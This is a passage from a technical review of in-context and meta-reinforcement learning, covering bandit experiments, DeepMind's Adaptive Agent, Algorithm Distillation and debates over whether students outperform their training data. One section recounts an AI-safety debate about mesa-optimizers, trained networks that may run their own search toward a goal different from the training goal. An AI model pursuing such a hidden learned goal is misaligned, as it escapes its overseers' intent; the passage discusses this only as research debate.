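To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate recordings of the Gittins method, and it then matched the Gittins method on new bandits. The network could therefore carry out the better procedure, but training for reward had not produced it. Imitation supplies a correct answer for every pull, whereas a reward after hundreds of pulls gives little information about which pulls mattered. This result weakens the claim that training for reward is always better, because imitating an excellent teacher worked better here.

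The teacher does not have to be a learning algorithm either. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) trained a transformer to predict the best action in a task from a log of exploratory behaviour. This requires knowing the best policy for every training task. A separate policy also produces the log, so the transformer gets no practice in exploring for itself. The case for training for reward is strongest when nobody can supply good answers.

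Duan and colleagues also used mazes seen in first person. The network trained on 1,000 small mazes, with two episodes in each, and was then tested on 1,000 new ones. When it reached the target, it took 52 steps on average in the first episode and 39 in the second. With more episodes the average rose again, reaching 44 by the fifth. The network sometimes failed to retain the target's location and searched again. Results varied greatly with the random starting weights.

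Wang and colleagues gave the clearest evidence that the inner procedure can differ in kind from the outer one. With Advantage Actor-Critic as the outer algorithm, they trained a network with only 48 memory units on 20,000 two-armed bandits, with 100 pulls each. On new bandits with independent arms, the network did better than UCB and Thompson sampling and somewhat worse than the Gittins index, although these results average the best five of 100 training settings.

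In another experiment, the payout rates changed quickly in some trials and slowly in others, and the network had to infer from the rewards alone which kind of trial it was in. It gave more weight to recent results in the fast-changing trials, and it outperformed a simple learning rule with the best fixed rate of adjustment.

A third experiment used a test from neuroscience. The agent chooses between two actions that usually lead to different places. A quarter of the time, an action leads to the other action's usual place instead. One place gives a reward far more often. If an action leads to its unusual place and a reward follows, a learner that simply repeats what worked will choose the same action again. A learner that plans using a model of where each action usually leads will choose the other action, which reaches the rewarding place more reliably. Advantage Actor-Critic does not build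 a model of its surroundings or plan with one, yet the network it trained made the choices expected of a planner. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that other explanations are possible. The network could have learned a suitable response to each combination of outcome and reward, without looking ahead.

### The Adaptive Agent

These networks were small, and their tasks were closely related. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) describes a later shift to transformers. The largest test of the idea with a transformer is DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, which Bauer, Baumli and colleagues presented in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023).

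The agent acts in XLand 2.0, a simulated three-dimensional world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. Each task has a goal, such as holding a black cube, and rules, some of them hidden, about what happens when certain objects meet. One test task starts without a black cube, and the agent has to discover which pair of objects creates one. Another pair disappears on contact, which can make the goal impossible until the next reset. Episodes last 10 to 40 seconds, and each training trial has one to six episodes.

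The outer algorithm, Muesli, adjusts the weights to increase reward and also trains the network to predict upcoming rewards and actions. The single-player version of the network had 353 million parameters, 169 million of them in the transformer. It trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks for 100 billion steps, which would take more than a century at 30 steps a second.

Bauer and colleagues tested the agent on 1,000 new tasks from the same generator. They divided its reward in the last episode of each trial by the reward it achieved after further training on the test tasks, which compares the agent with what the outer algorithm could add by changing the weights. More episodes led to higher scores on over 80% of the tasks. On the task with the black cube, the agent came close to the further-trained version with eight episodes.

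For comparison, 100 people tried 30 hand-designed tasks after practising on 23 others. Both the players and the agent improved with more episodes, and on most tasks the agent's scores rose at least as steeply as the players' did. The players reported delays in the game that may have lowered their scores. The agent failed a few tasks that the players could do, including one that required using an object as a tool to move another, which is extremely rare in XLand. The result shows that the agent adapts to a new XLand task in about as many attempts as a person, though it has had vastly more experience of XLand.

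Performance improved with the size of the transformer, from 6 million to 265 million parameters, and with the length of its memory. Both improvements were greater when the agent had more episodes. Agents trained on 25 billion tasks did better on new ones than agents trained on 200 million, especially if their transformers were larger. Agents trained with at most six episodes per trial stopped improving after about 13 episodes. Those trained with up to 24 kept improving in trials of more than half an hour.

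Reward and scale were not enough, however. A recurrent network without attention failed to adapt, and agents trained on randomly chosen tasks did much worse than those whose tasks were selected to be just within their ability. The 265-million-parameter transformer performed poorly when trained from scratch, so Bauer and colleagues had it imitate a smaller agent for the first 4 billion steps while it also trained for reward. It then clearly overtook an agent of the smaller size trained in the same way. Even a student the same size as its teacher ended up better than the teacher, after counting the teacher's experience as part of the student's. Here the student learned first with the help of imitation and then improved further through reward, so the two methods can be combined.

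Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, still present the Adaptive Agent as the culmination of this line of work. Newer systems have had mixed results on Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. *METTA* (2026) adds a long-term memory and reports success rates up to about 40 percentage points above other methods on types of task it was not trained on. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that matches ordinary meta-reinforcement learning on 45 training tasks but fails on the five held-out ones. The agent did adapt to a new reward for reaching a hidden target, which required only familiar movements. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) applies the trial objective to language models.

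### Was the inner algorithm a surprise?

The idea that one learning algorithm could give rise to another also drew attention in neuroscience. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes a 2018 proposal by Wang and others that slow changes in the connections of the brain's prefrontal cortex produce a network that can learn quickly through its activity alone. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications* (2020) called the effect "novel".

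In 2020, people working on AI safety disagreed about what to conclude from training that had produced a learning algorithm nobody had programmed. Some worried that training might produce systems that carry out their own search for ways to reach a goal, possibly a different goal from the one in training, and they thought this algorithm looked like an early example. They pointed out that experienced researchers had presented the effect as a discovery. They also argued that a network that quickly finds its way through new mazes must be doing something that counts as search, and that if the brain works like this too, such systems may be common.

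Critics replied that the result follows from basic reinforcement learning. The best policy for a bandit has to track past rewards and use them, so an algorithm that trains a network for reward on bandits can be expected to find a policy close to the best one. They concluded that the result should not change anyone's mind about future systems. They were willing to say that the network had learned a learning algorithm, but thought it equally correct to say that it responds to its observations. They added that one cannot tell from a network's good behaviour whether it is searching or has memorised what to do in each case. One critic was puzzled by the original researchers' surprise and counted it as some evidence that the result was not obvious.

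The critics are right that the objective rewards this behaviour. But the objective only defines the best outcome, and training can fall far short of it, as RL² did with 50 arms and the largest Adaptive Agent did without a teacher. How close a given method comes to the Bayes-optimal procedure was an open empirical question in 2016, and it still is for large ranges of tasks. The scores in these experiments cannot settle the worry about search, because that depends on what happens inside the network.

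## The case that these models recognise tasks and do not learn

In the navigation experiments in DeepMind's Algorithm Distillation paper, the new tasks differed from the training tasks only in where the agent had to go. Marks argues that a very simple rule would be enough to handle them. According to Marks, many people who skimmed the paper mistakenly thought the transformer had trained on records of many different Atari games and then learned to play one it had never seen. Learning an unseen game that way would be hard to explain unless the network contained a fairly general reinforcement-learning algorithm.

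### A rule that produces a learning curve

The rule that Marks suspects has three steps:

1. Look in the log for an earlier episode that ended with a reward.
2. If there is one, walk to the square where that episode ended.
3. If there is none, move more or less at random.

Suppose the goal is again at column 8, row 2, and that the agent stays put once it reaches a rewarded square. In episode 1 the log is empty, so the agent wanders and gets a return of 0. It also wanders and gets 0 in each of the next ten episodes. In episode 12 it reaches the goal by chance at step 16 and stays there, for a return of 5. In episode 13 the log contains an episode that ended with a reward, so the agent walks to the rewarded square in six steps and gets a return of 15, as it does in every later episode.

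The return in this run is flat, then jumps, then is flat again. But researchers usually plot an average over many runs, and Laskin and colleagues averaged 100 for each curve. Suppose that a wandering agent has a 5% chance of finding this goal in any one episode, and that its return is 5 on average when it does (both figures are invented). The average over many runs would look like this:

| Episode | Runs that have already found the goal | Average return |
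|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.25 |
| 10 | 37% | 5.7 |
| 20 | 62% | 9.4 |
| 50 | 92% | 13.8 |
| 100 | 99% | 14.9 |

The average rises smoothly although no single agent improves gradually. The rule also needs little context, because one successful episode is enough and each later success replaces it before it drops out of the log. This fits the finding that two to four episodes of context were enough in the small grid rooms.

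Marks expects the real transformer to be somewhat more complicated. It may act more clumsily when the log looks like the early part of a learning history, and it may try another part of the room after a failed episode. He doubts that such behaviours would together form a general algorithm.

A perfect learner would also go back to a rewarded square, which is a difficulty for both sides. *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer* (2024) describes a 10 by 10 version of Dark Room in which an episode has as many steps as the room has squares. The best strategy there is to visit every square in the first episode and walk straight to the goal after that. This strategy is hardly more complicated than Marks's rule and differs from it only in how the agent searches. A high return in Dark Room therefore cannot show that a network has learned anything more general.

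### How to tell the rule from a better learner

Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *Agentic In-Context Learning*, propose a way to find out more. They compare a network with several candidate algorithms on histories for which the candidates would choose different actions. The distance between two policies π and μ is

d(π, μ) = Σᵢ wᵢ · TV(π(· | hᵢ), μ(· | hᵢ)),

where hᵢ is one of the chosen histories and wᵢ is its weight, with the weights adding up to one. TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the differences between the probabilities that the two policies give to each action.

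In Dark Room, a useful history would be three episodes that have covered everything except the upper right part of the room without finding a reward. At the start of the fourth episode, an agent that follows Marks's rule still chooses at random, giving each of the five actions a probability of 20%. A systematic searcher gives 50% each to right and up. The distance between these two distributions is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 0.6. If a trained network gives 45% to right, 40% to up and 5% to each of the others, its distance is 0.15 from the searcher and 0.45 from the random agent.

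Wu and colleagues deliberately search for histories where the candidates disagree, because ordinary play may rarely produce them. The method identifies the closest candidate on the list, but two different computations inside a network can still produce the same actions.

One could also look inside the network. Laskin and colleagues' attention maps show that their transformer draws on several earlier episodes when it chooses an action, but so would a network that only searched its log for a reward. Levoso Fernández, in *Algorithm Distillation Interpretability*, proposed to reproduce the experiment and work out whether the model does reinforcement learning in context or something simpler. This is more feasible than it would be for a large language model, because the original transformers had only four layers. *From Memories to Maps* reports such an analysis of a transformer trained to predict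 the best action in grid rooms and branching mazes. The network stored intermediate results in its memory of past steps and used them when it had to decide, a strategy that did not match the standard kinds of reinforcement learning. That transformer was trained differently, so we can't infer from it what Algorithm Distillation produces, but the result shows that Marks's rule and a textbook algorithm are not the only possibilities.

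### What the expert-only transformer shows

Marks has an explanation for why the transformer trained only on experts failed to learn in Dark Room, a result that might seem to refute him. In his account, the experts' rewards carried no information. Every episode in the data ended in success, so training never taught the network to respond differently to a reward and to its absence. He guesses that it goes to the same goal position from training in every episode. Unless the real goal lies on the way, it never gets a reward or changes course.

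A habit of going wherever the last episode ended would have this effect, and would also explain why the expert-only transformer stayed near the level of the episodes the researchers put in its context. Laskin and colleagues give a slightly different reason for the failure, the lack of searching in the expert data, and Marks agrees. The transformer that saw failures may have learned how to improve a policy, or only when to wander and when to go back. Comparing it with the expert-only transformer cannot show which it learned.

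Neither explanation accounts for a puzzle raised by one reader of Marks's post. A transformer that imitates an entire learning history should reproduce its long period of failure, yet this one stopped failing much sooner than its source. The reader suggested that repeating a successful episode may be so easy to learn that the transformer learns it at the expense of the rest. The gap is partly due to how the researchers prepared the data. Saving each of 100 actors separately, or keeping only every tenth episode, leaves much less failure in the record than the source algorithm went through.

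### Watermaze and the narrowness of the tests

The reader who raised the puzzle about failure also suggested that Watermaze, where the agent finds its way from images, is a larger problem than a grid room. Marks replied that his explanation stays the same, namely that the agent goes back to where the previous episode ended if that episode ended with a reward.

Watermaze rules out the sceptical account that the network memorised a solution for every platform position, because there are infinitely many positions and an exact repeat of a training task is practically impossible. The network must also recognise a place from the patterns on the walls and work out how to reach it again, which is a considerable skill. But it could have acquired that skill in training, and then it would only have to discover one location during a trial. Watermaze is therefore weak evidence against Marks's rule.

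Marks says he would change his mind if a transformer trained only on Dark Room could learn in context to collect keys and unlock boxes. He would take that as strong evidence of a "mesa-optimizer", a trained network that runs its own optimisation process. The Dark Key-to-Door results do not meet this condition, because Laskin and colleagues trained separate transformers on histories from that environment. In Dark Key-to-Door, a transformer that had learned only to return to rewarded squares would probably go back to the key in every episode and wait there, collecting one of the two possible rewards. A more general learner would learn that waiting earns nothing more and start looking for the door.

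These are limits of the experiments, and the method may be capable of more. Laskin and colleagues chose environments with many tasks, where the agent could not easily tell from its observations which task it faced, and where several episodes fit in the transformer's context. They ruled out Atari partly because one episode can last thousands of steps. Another reader pointed out to Marks that later work could test harder tasks, and that the transformer may have distilled an algorithm to some extent even if a simple rule could explain the scores so far. These are good reasons not to conclude that the method can go no further, but they are not evidence that the transformer had already learned a general algorithm.

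A more pessimistic argument in the same discussion concerns the method itself. In a large environment where actions have partly random results, an agent needs many observations, far more than one success, to estimate what its actions do, but old observations keep dropping out of the context. On this view, learning in context will add very little to what ordinary training achieves.

### Recognising a task is also a way of learning

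Recognising a task and learning are less distinct than the sceptics suggest. An agent in Dark Room chooses where to look and finds the goal without being told where it is. In Bayesian terms, this is learning, because each observation changes the probabilities of the hypotheses and the agent acts on the new probabilities.

Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm for bandits, works by recognising tasks. It picks a possible task at random according to the current probabilities and acts as if that task were the real one. Its general form is called posterior sampling. In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the best action in bandits and other decision problems, and showed that the trained model can be understood as an efficient form of posterior sampling. If recognising tasks does not count as learning,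 then Thompson sampling is not a learning algorithm either.

Byrnes answers the Bayesian argument by saying that such inference can only do as well as the set of hypotheses it chooses from. He thinks the right hypothesis for the discoveries he cares about lies far outside that set. This moves the dispute from whether the network learns to how much it could learn. Picking one goal out of 81 takes about 6.3 bits of information, or six or seven yes-or-no questions. XLand has more than 10⁴⁰ tasks, and picking one of those would take about 133 bits. No network could store a separate solution for each, so the Adaptive Agent has to combine what it knows about objects, rules and goals. One could still call this recognition, but the word would then cover much of what people ordinarily call learning. It would not cover inventing a strategy that combines nothing familiar.

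### Learning from a teacher and learning how to learn

Byrnes also complains that research on Algorithm Distillation fails to distinguish between two things a network might get from a teacher's learning history: knowledge about the tasks, such as which strategy works, and the ability to discover strategies as the teacher did. He finds only the second exciting.

His example is a friend trying to beat a boss, a powerful enemy in a video game. The friend needs an hour and 20 attempts, and spends most of that time working out where the boss's weak point is. You watch, then win on your second attempt, after five minutes. You were far faster only because you copied your friend's strategy. You learned how to beat the boss, but your speed doesn't show whether you could have found the weak point yourself.

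The example shows why a steeper learning curve does not prove that a student learns better than its source algorithm. If the histories run to the end of the source's training, they contain the finished strategy as well as the process of finding it, so the student can copy the strategy and skip most of the process.

The analogy fits Dark Key-to-Door only in part, because most of the test tasks there were new. To match that experiment, you would have to watch your friend fight a thousand bosses, each with its weak point in a different place, and then face one that neither of you had met. You would know from watching that the boss has a weak point and that hitting it again works, but you would still have to find it. You would have picked up a way of learning, though one that works only on bosses of this kind. Byrnes's distinction is therefore partly a matter of degree, and a paper that calls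 the student a better learner should say which parts of the solution were the same across the training tasks.

The same doubt applies to networks trained for reward, which have no teacher. In the slot-machine experiment, the outer algorithm trained the network over many trials to start with the informative eleventh arm, so during a trial the network only had to find out which arm was good. A sceptic can say that the clever part, learning to try the eleventh arm first, happened while the weights were changing.

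As far as Byrnes can tell, nobody has ever demonstrated in-context reinforcement learning "in the sense that matters". He says that real reinforcement-learning algorithms work out complicated things that nobody has shown them, whereas these networks seem able to do only what closely resembles the behaviour they have seen from a teacher. Moeini and colleagues use a much weaker definition, which requires only that an agent solve new tasks by using its context, with its parameters fixed. In-context reinforcement learning clearly exists by that definition, and an agent with Marks's rule would qualify.

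Byrnes bases his claim partly on what the papers don't report. He argues that if a student had found an ingenious strategy that its source algorithm never used, the researchers would have noticed and made it the centre of their paper. This is some evidence for his claim, but he says he had read only three papers of this kind, and many of the experiments left little room for such a discovery. For example, when the source algorithm already gets nearly the best possible return in a 9 by 9 room, the student can't find a much better strategy.

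Later theoretical work has shown that a network with fixed weights can carry out genuine reinforcement-learning updates. In *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, Liang and Lai (2026) trained simplified transformers to mimic such updates on small, randomly generated tasks, and the networks performed well on random tasks they had not seen. Returning to a remembered square would not explain their performance on new tasks. But the networks learned update rules that people had already designed, and the tasks were small, so this is still some way from the open-ended discovery that Byrnes has in mind.

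### Three questions that experiments can answer

The two sceptics' claims lead to different predictions from their opponents' claims, though arguing about the word "learning" will not settle much of the disagreement.

An experiment could test whether the student can do better than anything in its training data by ending the learning histories before the source algorithm has found its best strategy. This would be like the friend in Byrnes's example giving up before finding the weak point. Someone who had only picked up strategies by watching would then be stuck too, while someone who had learned how to look for weak points might go on to win.

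The student could pass the first test in Dark Room by searching more thoroughly than its source, and still fail when a task has a different structure. Marks's keys and boxes test whether it can handle such unfamiliar tasks. The result depends on how different the new task is, so we could conclude little from a single success or failure without knowing what the old and new tasks share.

One way to tell learning from task recognition is to check whether a model keeps improving over long periods. An agent that follows Marks's rule learns one fact in a trial and nothing afterwards. Byrnes's examples of real learning include AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that became an expert at board games by playing against itself, and a person who spends 20 years in a new career. Byrnes believes no network can match these while its weights stay fixed. Testing that claim requires a task that still leaves something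 to discover after thousands of episodes, and a trial much longer than the histories or trials used in training.

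## Can the student do better than anything in its training data?

Byrnes proposed a test in which researchers cut the learning histories short before training a transformer on them. If the transformer has learned to improve as the source algorithm does, its score should keep rising past the last recorded score, as the source's would have. Byrnes thinks the test would be easy to run because it needs only one environment, and he expects the transformer to fail.

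### What the cut-off test would measure

Suppose again that A3C's return in Dark Key-to-Door rises in a straight line from 0 to 2 over 1,000 episodes, and that the researchers keep every tenth episode. If they also discard everything after episode 500, 50 episodes remain, and the last has a return of 1.00. A transformer that imitates this history well will reach 1.00 in its 50th episode on a new task, so the test begins with the 51st. The transformer passes if its return keeps rising towards 2. If the return stays near 1.00, the transformer has only learned to match A3C's performance at episode 500 in fewer episodes.

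The training objective does not determine which of these will happen. The loss measures only how well the network predicts recorded actions, and none of those comes from a policy with a return above 1.00. Beyond that return, the outcome depends on how the network generalises. One reason to expect further progress is that its context holds only a few episodes, so the context in episode 51 looks much like the context in episode 50, where the right prediction was a slight improvement. But later improvements can require different skills from earlier ones. If A3C spends the first 500 episodes learning to find the key and the next 500 learning to go on to the door, the shortened history has no example of the second skill.

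The researchers would have to cut each history at a set score rather than a set episode. A3C probably learns to reach a goal next to the centre of Dark Room sooner than one in a corner. If every history stopped at the same episode, some would still contain a finished policy, and the transformer could apply what it learned from those to the harder goals.

A transformer could also pass the test just by removing randomness. Reinforcement-learning agents usually take some actions at random during training to explore. A transformer that copied the last recorded policy but always took its most probable action could therefore score higher than the recordings without having learned anything more. A fair comparison would use the last recorded policy with its randomness switched off.

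Nobody appears to have published this test. The histories that Laskin and colleagues used covered all of A3C's learning, and in Beaussant and Mounsif's four robot tasks the transformer never passed its source's final score. In the closest attempt, an informal one, a reader of Byrnes's article trained a small recurrent network to imitate 50 steps of UCB on slot machines and reports that it kept learning until step 100. A learned procedure can therefore keep working beyond the length of its training recordings, at least in a simple case. But UCB applies the same short formula at every step, so the network did not have to find a new kind of improvement.

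### The dispute over gapped histories

Another reader thought a published paper had already passed the test. In *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2023) recorded training histories of PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and left gaps in them. With a gap of three, the histories show how the agent behaved at the start, after three updates, after six, and so on. This makes the transformer improve faster, as skipping episodes does. The reader pointed to a graph on which the transformer's return climbs far above a flat curve, and took the flat curve to be PPO.

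Byrnes replied that a transformer cannot learn to improve by imitating a teacher that does not improve. He guessed that PPO had run for much longer than the 31 episodes on the graph and that the transformer had trained on all of it. The reader agreed after looking at a second graph, in which a transformer trained with a gap of eight was close to the best return after about 40 episodes, while PPO was still doing poorly. But a gap of eight means the transformer's 40 episodes correspond to about 320 of PPO's. We can't tell from a steeper curve on such a graph whether the student ever scored higher than its source eventually did.

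The work is also a chapter of Kirsch's doctoral thesis, *Automating AI Research* (2025), which labels the flat curve "Random policy". The task there is to control Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. The transformer already beat random movement in its first episode, which Kirsch attributes to knowledge of the task from training, but a student can beat random movement without surpassing its source.

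The second graph comes from a 3 by 3 grid with the goal always in the same place. Kirsch also tried the largest possible gap there, training the transformer to predict the actions of the best policy in the data from the start. Kirsch reports that the network then "simply learns the optimal policy". This is the extreme form of Byrnes's example of the friend and the boss. As the gap grows, the learning curve gets steeper because the student has less left to discover.

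Kirsch hoped that leaving gaps would let the student outperform the algorithm that produced the data, and perhaps find a different kind of learning algorithm. The results so far support only the claim that the student learns faster. In a harder experiment, Kirsch randomly scrambled Ant's observations and actions so that the network could not memorize one solution. The transformer then tended to need fewer steps than PPO but levelled off at a much lower return. Kirsch expects a wider range of tasks, larger models and longer contexts to help. The slides for the 2023 paper modestly describe the method as distilling "an accelerated PPO" into a transformer.

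### Beating a noisy teacher

Zisman and colleagues claim that a student trained on their histories, in which noise gradually fades, can beat the best policy in its data. This is less surprising than it sounds, because a student can beat a noisy teacher just by making fewer mistakes.

Suppose a demonstrator in Dark Room knows that the goal is three squares to the right. At each step it takes the correct action with probability 60% and each of the other four with probability 10%, so it makes the three-step walk without a mistake in 0.6³, or about 22%, of attempts. A student that has located the goal and always takes the most common recorded action will make the walk every time, and so score higher than the demonstrator. A transformer could also continue the trend in the histories. If the share of random actions falls from 60% to 50% and then to 40%, the transformer could go on to 30%, even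 if no recorded episode had so few random actions.

Both effects end once the noise is gone, leaving the policy to which the researchers added it. If that policy takes a wrong turn somewhere, so will the student. The student should therefore be compared with the policy without noise. A student that beat that policy would have learned more than the behavior the noise had hidden.

*In-Context Exploration-Exploitation for Reinforcement Learning* (Dai, Tomasi and Ghiassian, 2024) shows how much the order of the training episodes matters. The demonstrator knows where the goal is. It moves towards the goal with probability 1 − ε and otherwise takes an action that brings it no closer, with ε drawn at random between 0 and 1 for each episode. The dataset contains 50 such episodes for each Dark Room task. A transformer that imitated them in random order ended up slightly below the demonstrator's average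 return. The same kind of transformer, trained on the episodes sorted from noisiest to cleanest, could solve new tasks by the end of a trial.

The sorted histories contain no learning, because the demonstrator knew the goal from the beginning. The result also does not pass the cut-off test, because Dai and colleagues compared the students with the demonstrator's average, not with its best episodes. The lowest of 50 random values of ε is about 0.02 on average, so nearly every history includes an episode in which the demonstrator walks almost straight to the goal.

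### Supplying the right answers

Lee and colleagues' Decision-Pretrained Transformer can learn from a record of much worse behaviour, which may come from an agent acting at random. Its training examples include the best action as a label, but at test time it has only the record.

The formula for the network with the lowest possible loss resembles the one that Ma and colleagues derived for imitation:

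π(a | s, D) = Σ_M P(M | D) · π*_M(a | s)

Here D is the record, s is the current situation, and π*_M is the best policy for task M. Ma and colleagues' formula used the source algorithm's behaviour instead of π*_M. The new formula gives each action the probability that it is the best, given the record. For a single decision, choosing an action with these probabilities is exactly posterior sampling.

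In the two-armed bandit where one arm pays 90% of the time and the other 10%, a win on the left arm makes it 90% likely that the left arm is the good one. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer would then pull left 90% of the time and right 10%. Left pays with a probability of 0.82 and right with 0.18, so the expected payout is

0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.756.

The random agent that produced the record gets 0.50 on the same pull. The student does better than the behaviour in its context, but it could not have learned to do so from that behaviour alone. It also needed labels from someone who knew which arm was good in every training task. Those labels are part of the training data, and no student can do better on average than by following them.

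The labels can also leave out useful behaviour. In Wang and colleagues' slot machine with eleven arms, pulling the eleventh reveals which arm pays 5. Someone who already knew which arm that was would never pull the eleventh, so it never appears as a label, and a network trained on those labels learns to avoid the most informative action in the game.

### Learning from recorded rewards

A student can also learn from the recorded rewards without labels, and this lets it outperform its data in a stronger sense. Suppose the training data consist of many two-armed bandit trials by an agent that pulls at random. After a win, the agent repeats the same arm half the time and receives an average reward of 0.82. The other half of the time, it switches and receives an average of 0.18. A network that learns to predict rewards from these trials will learn this difference. If it then chooses the arm with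 the higher predicted reward, it will repeat an arm after a win and switch after a loss, a rule that no agent in the data followed.

| What the network learns to predict from random play | What it does after a win | Expected payout of the next pull |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded action | Pulls either arm, 50% each | 0.50 |
| The best arm, given as a label | Repeats the arm 90% of the time | 0.756 |
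| The reward from each arm | Always repeats the arm | 0.82 |

In longer problems, the network must predict the total reward still to come, and its predictions depend on how training calculates that total. Random play on the slot machine with eleven arms earns about 1.32 per pull. If training credits each first pull with its own reward plus the rewards from the four pulls that followed it in the data, the eleventh arm is worth 0.55 + 4 × 1.32, or about 5.8, and an ordinary arm is worth 1.4 + 4 × 1.32, or about 6.7. Pulling the eleventh arm first looks like a mistake because the random agent never used the information that arm revealed.

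DQN and related methods instead assume that the agent will make the best choices from then on, which makes the eleventh arm worth 0.55 + 4 × 5 = 20.55. An ordinary arm is worth about 17.4, since it has a one in ten chance of being the good one and the agent can pull the eleventh arm next if it isn't. By combining a first pull from some trials with a well-chosen second pull from others, the network can find a strategy worth 20.55 in data from an agent that averaged 6.6 per trial. This works only if the data include the necessary pulls. If the random agent had never pulled the eleventh arm, the network would have to estimate that arm's value without data.

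Dai and colleagues tested a method between imitation and reward maximisation. In training, their transformer receives a signal that is 1 if an episode's return beats all the earlier ones and 0 otherwise. In testing, they always set this signal to 1 to ask for an improvement each time. They also multiply each recorded action's term in the loss by U(a)/π(a | o), where U gives every action the same probability and π is the demonstrator's probability of taking that action. If there are five actions and the demonstrator goes left 70% of the time and right 20%, the multipliers are 0.2 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 0.29 for left and 0.2 ÷ 0.2 = 1 for right. Left and right then have equal total weight, so the choice between them depends on the rewards.

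Dai and colleagues tested this method in a version of Dark Room where the demonstrator went left two-thirds of the time wherever the goal was, using only goals in the right-hand part of the room. The demonstrator had at best a 1 in 27 chance of walking directly to a goal three squares to the right. The transformer trained on sorted histories copied the drift to the left and failed. The one trained with both the improvement signal and the correction explored the right side and did clearly better than one without the correction. This is some of the best evidence that a student can overcome a weakness of its source. However, they did not plot the demonstrator's return in this room, so the size of the student's advantage over it is unknown. The correction also requires knowing how likely the demonstrator was to take each action.

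They also trained a transformer to search for the lowest of 1,024 points on an unknown surface. The training data came from a rule that had access to the height of every point and picked points at random, with lower points more likely. Even at its most selective, the rule picked the lowest point only about 1% of the time. No pick depended on earlier ones, so the data contained no examples of searching. The transformer nevertheless searched about as efficiently on 16 standard test functions as an established method designed for such problems. But, as with the labels, the rule that generated the training data already had access to the answers.

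There is less evidence from data without such inside knowledge. In 2025, researchers used a reinforcement-learning objective to fine-tune the language model Llama 3.1 on Frozen Lake, a grid game where the player has to avoid holes. They report that it solved new maps and learned robustly from data of varying quality. *Filtering Learning Histories Enhances* (2025) keeps imitation as the objective but selects the histories. Each history stays in the training set with a probability that depends on how much and how steadily the source improved in it. The paper's reason is that poor behaviour in the histories still harms the student, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that students routinely do better than their data. Filtering gives the student a better selection of examples to copy, but it doesn't add any that are better than the best in the original data.

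### A robot trained on learning histories

*VLRLA* reports an apparent case of a student outperforming reinforcement learning on harder tasks. The method starts with π0.5, a pretrained model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. The researchers fine-tuned it on simulated tasks and recorded how it improved. They then froze the original model and trained an additional network, with a memory of earlier episodes and rewards, to imitate the recorded progress. Each success rate comes from 128 randomised versions of a task.

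On the six tasks in the training data, the student succeeded 66.2% of the time on average, compared with 59.2% for GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that changes the model's weights. On six other tasks the two were almost equal, at 60.6% for the student and 60.8% for GRPO.

But the student's training data probably didn't come from GRPO. According to the paper's appendix, the histories were collected with PPO over 25 rounds of updates. The results don't include PPO's final scores, so they can't show whether the student surpassed its training data. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) found that GRPO consistently did worse than PPO when fine-tuning another robot model, so the algorithm that produced the student's data may well have scored higher than the GRPO results suggest.

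The lead on the familiar tasks also depends entirely on one of them, in which the robot hands over a microphone.

| Task in the training data | π0.5 before fine-tuning on histories | GRPO | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over a microphone | 38.3% | 32.8% | 78.9% |
| Pick up various bottles | 58.6% | 77.3% | 75.8% |
| Place one object to the left of another | 67.2% | 81.2% | 71.9% |
| Place an object on a stand | 71.1% | 87.5% | 90.6% |
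| Place a phone on a stand | 36.7% | 50.8% | 50.8% |
| Scan an object | 19.5% | 25.8% | 28.9% |
| Average | 48.6% | 59.2% | 66.2% |
| Average without the microphone | 50.6% | 64.5% | 63.6% |

GRPO scored higher than the original model on the other five tasks but lower on the microphone task, so its microphone run seems to have failed. If PPO succeeded on that task, the student's success could simply have come from PPO.

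With 128 attempts, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 128), or 4.4 percentage points, so its 95% confidence interval extends nearly 9 points in each direction. Averages over several tasks are more precise. If the attempts are independent, the difference between the two six-task averages has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the student's 7-point lead is unlikely to be luck in the test attempts. GRPO's leads without the microphone task (0.9 points, standard error 2.4) and on the unfamiliar tasks (0.2 points, standard error 1.9) are too small to show a clear difference. These standard errors don't include variation between training runs, which could easily be larger.

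The result on the unfamiliar tasks is hard to interpret because the paper does not state which tasks GRPO practised on. If GRPO trained on all twelve, the student matched it on the six unfamiliar tasks without changing any weights, which would be impressive. If GRPO trained only on the first six, both methods merely carried over what they had learned there, and the learning histories brought no advantage over ordinary fine-tuning.

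Another comparison casts some doubt on how much the student learned from rewards on the unfamiliar tasks. The researchers trained RoboTTT, another method with a memory, on the same data without the rewards. It succeeded 58.6% of the time, only 2.0 points less than the student, with a standard error of 1.9. They wrote their own version of RoboTTT because its code was not yet available.

The experiments with a real robot arm allow a direct comparison between the student and its training data. The robot had to put an apple, a starfruit or a grape into a bowl or onto a plate. In the training histories, a person controlled the robot for none of the episode in the first stage, a third in the second, two-thirds in the third, and nearly all of it in the last. The student then made four attempts in a row, with 45 runs in all.

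| Stage of the history, or attempt by the student | Success in the training data | Success of the student |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 42% |
| 2 | 56% | 49% |
| 3 | 81% | 60% |
| 4 | 93% | 62% |

The student improved from one attempt to the next and ended above the original model's 47%, but it remained far below the last stage of its data. A skilled human operator is a demanding standard, and the student had only four attempts. Still, this is the only place in the paper where both the student's and the teacher's scores are available.

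### A version of the test that could settle the question

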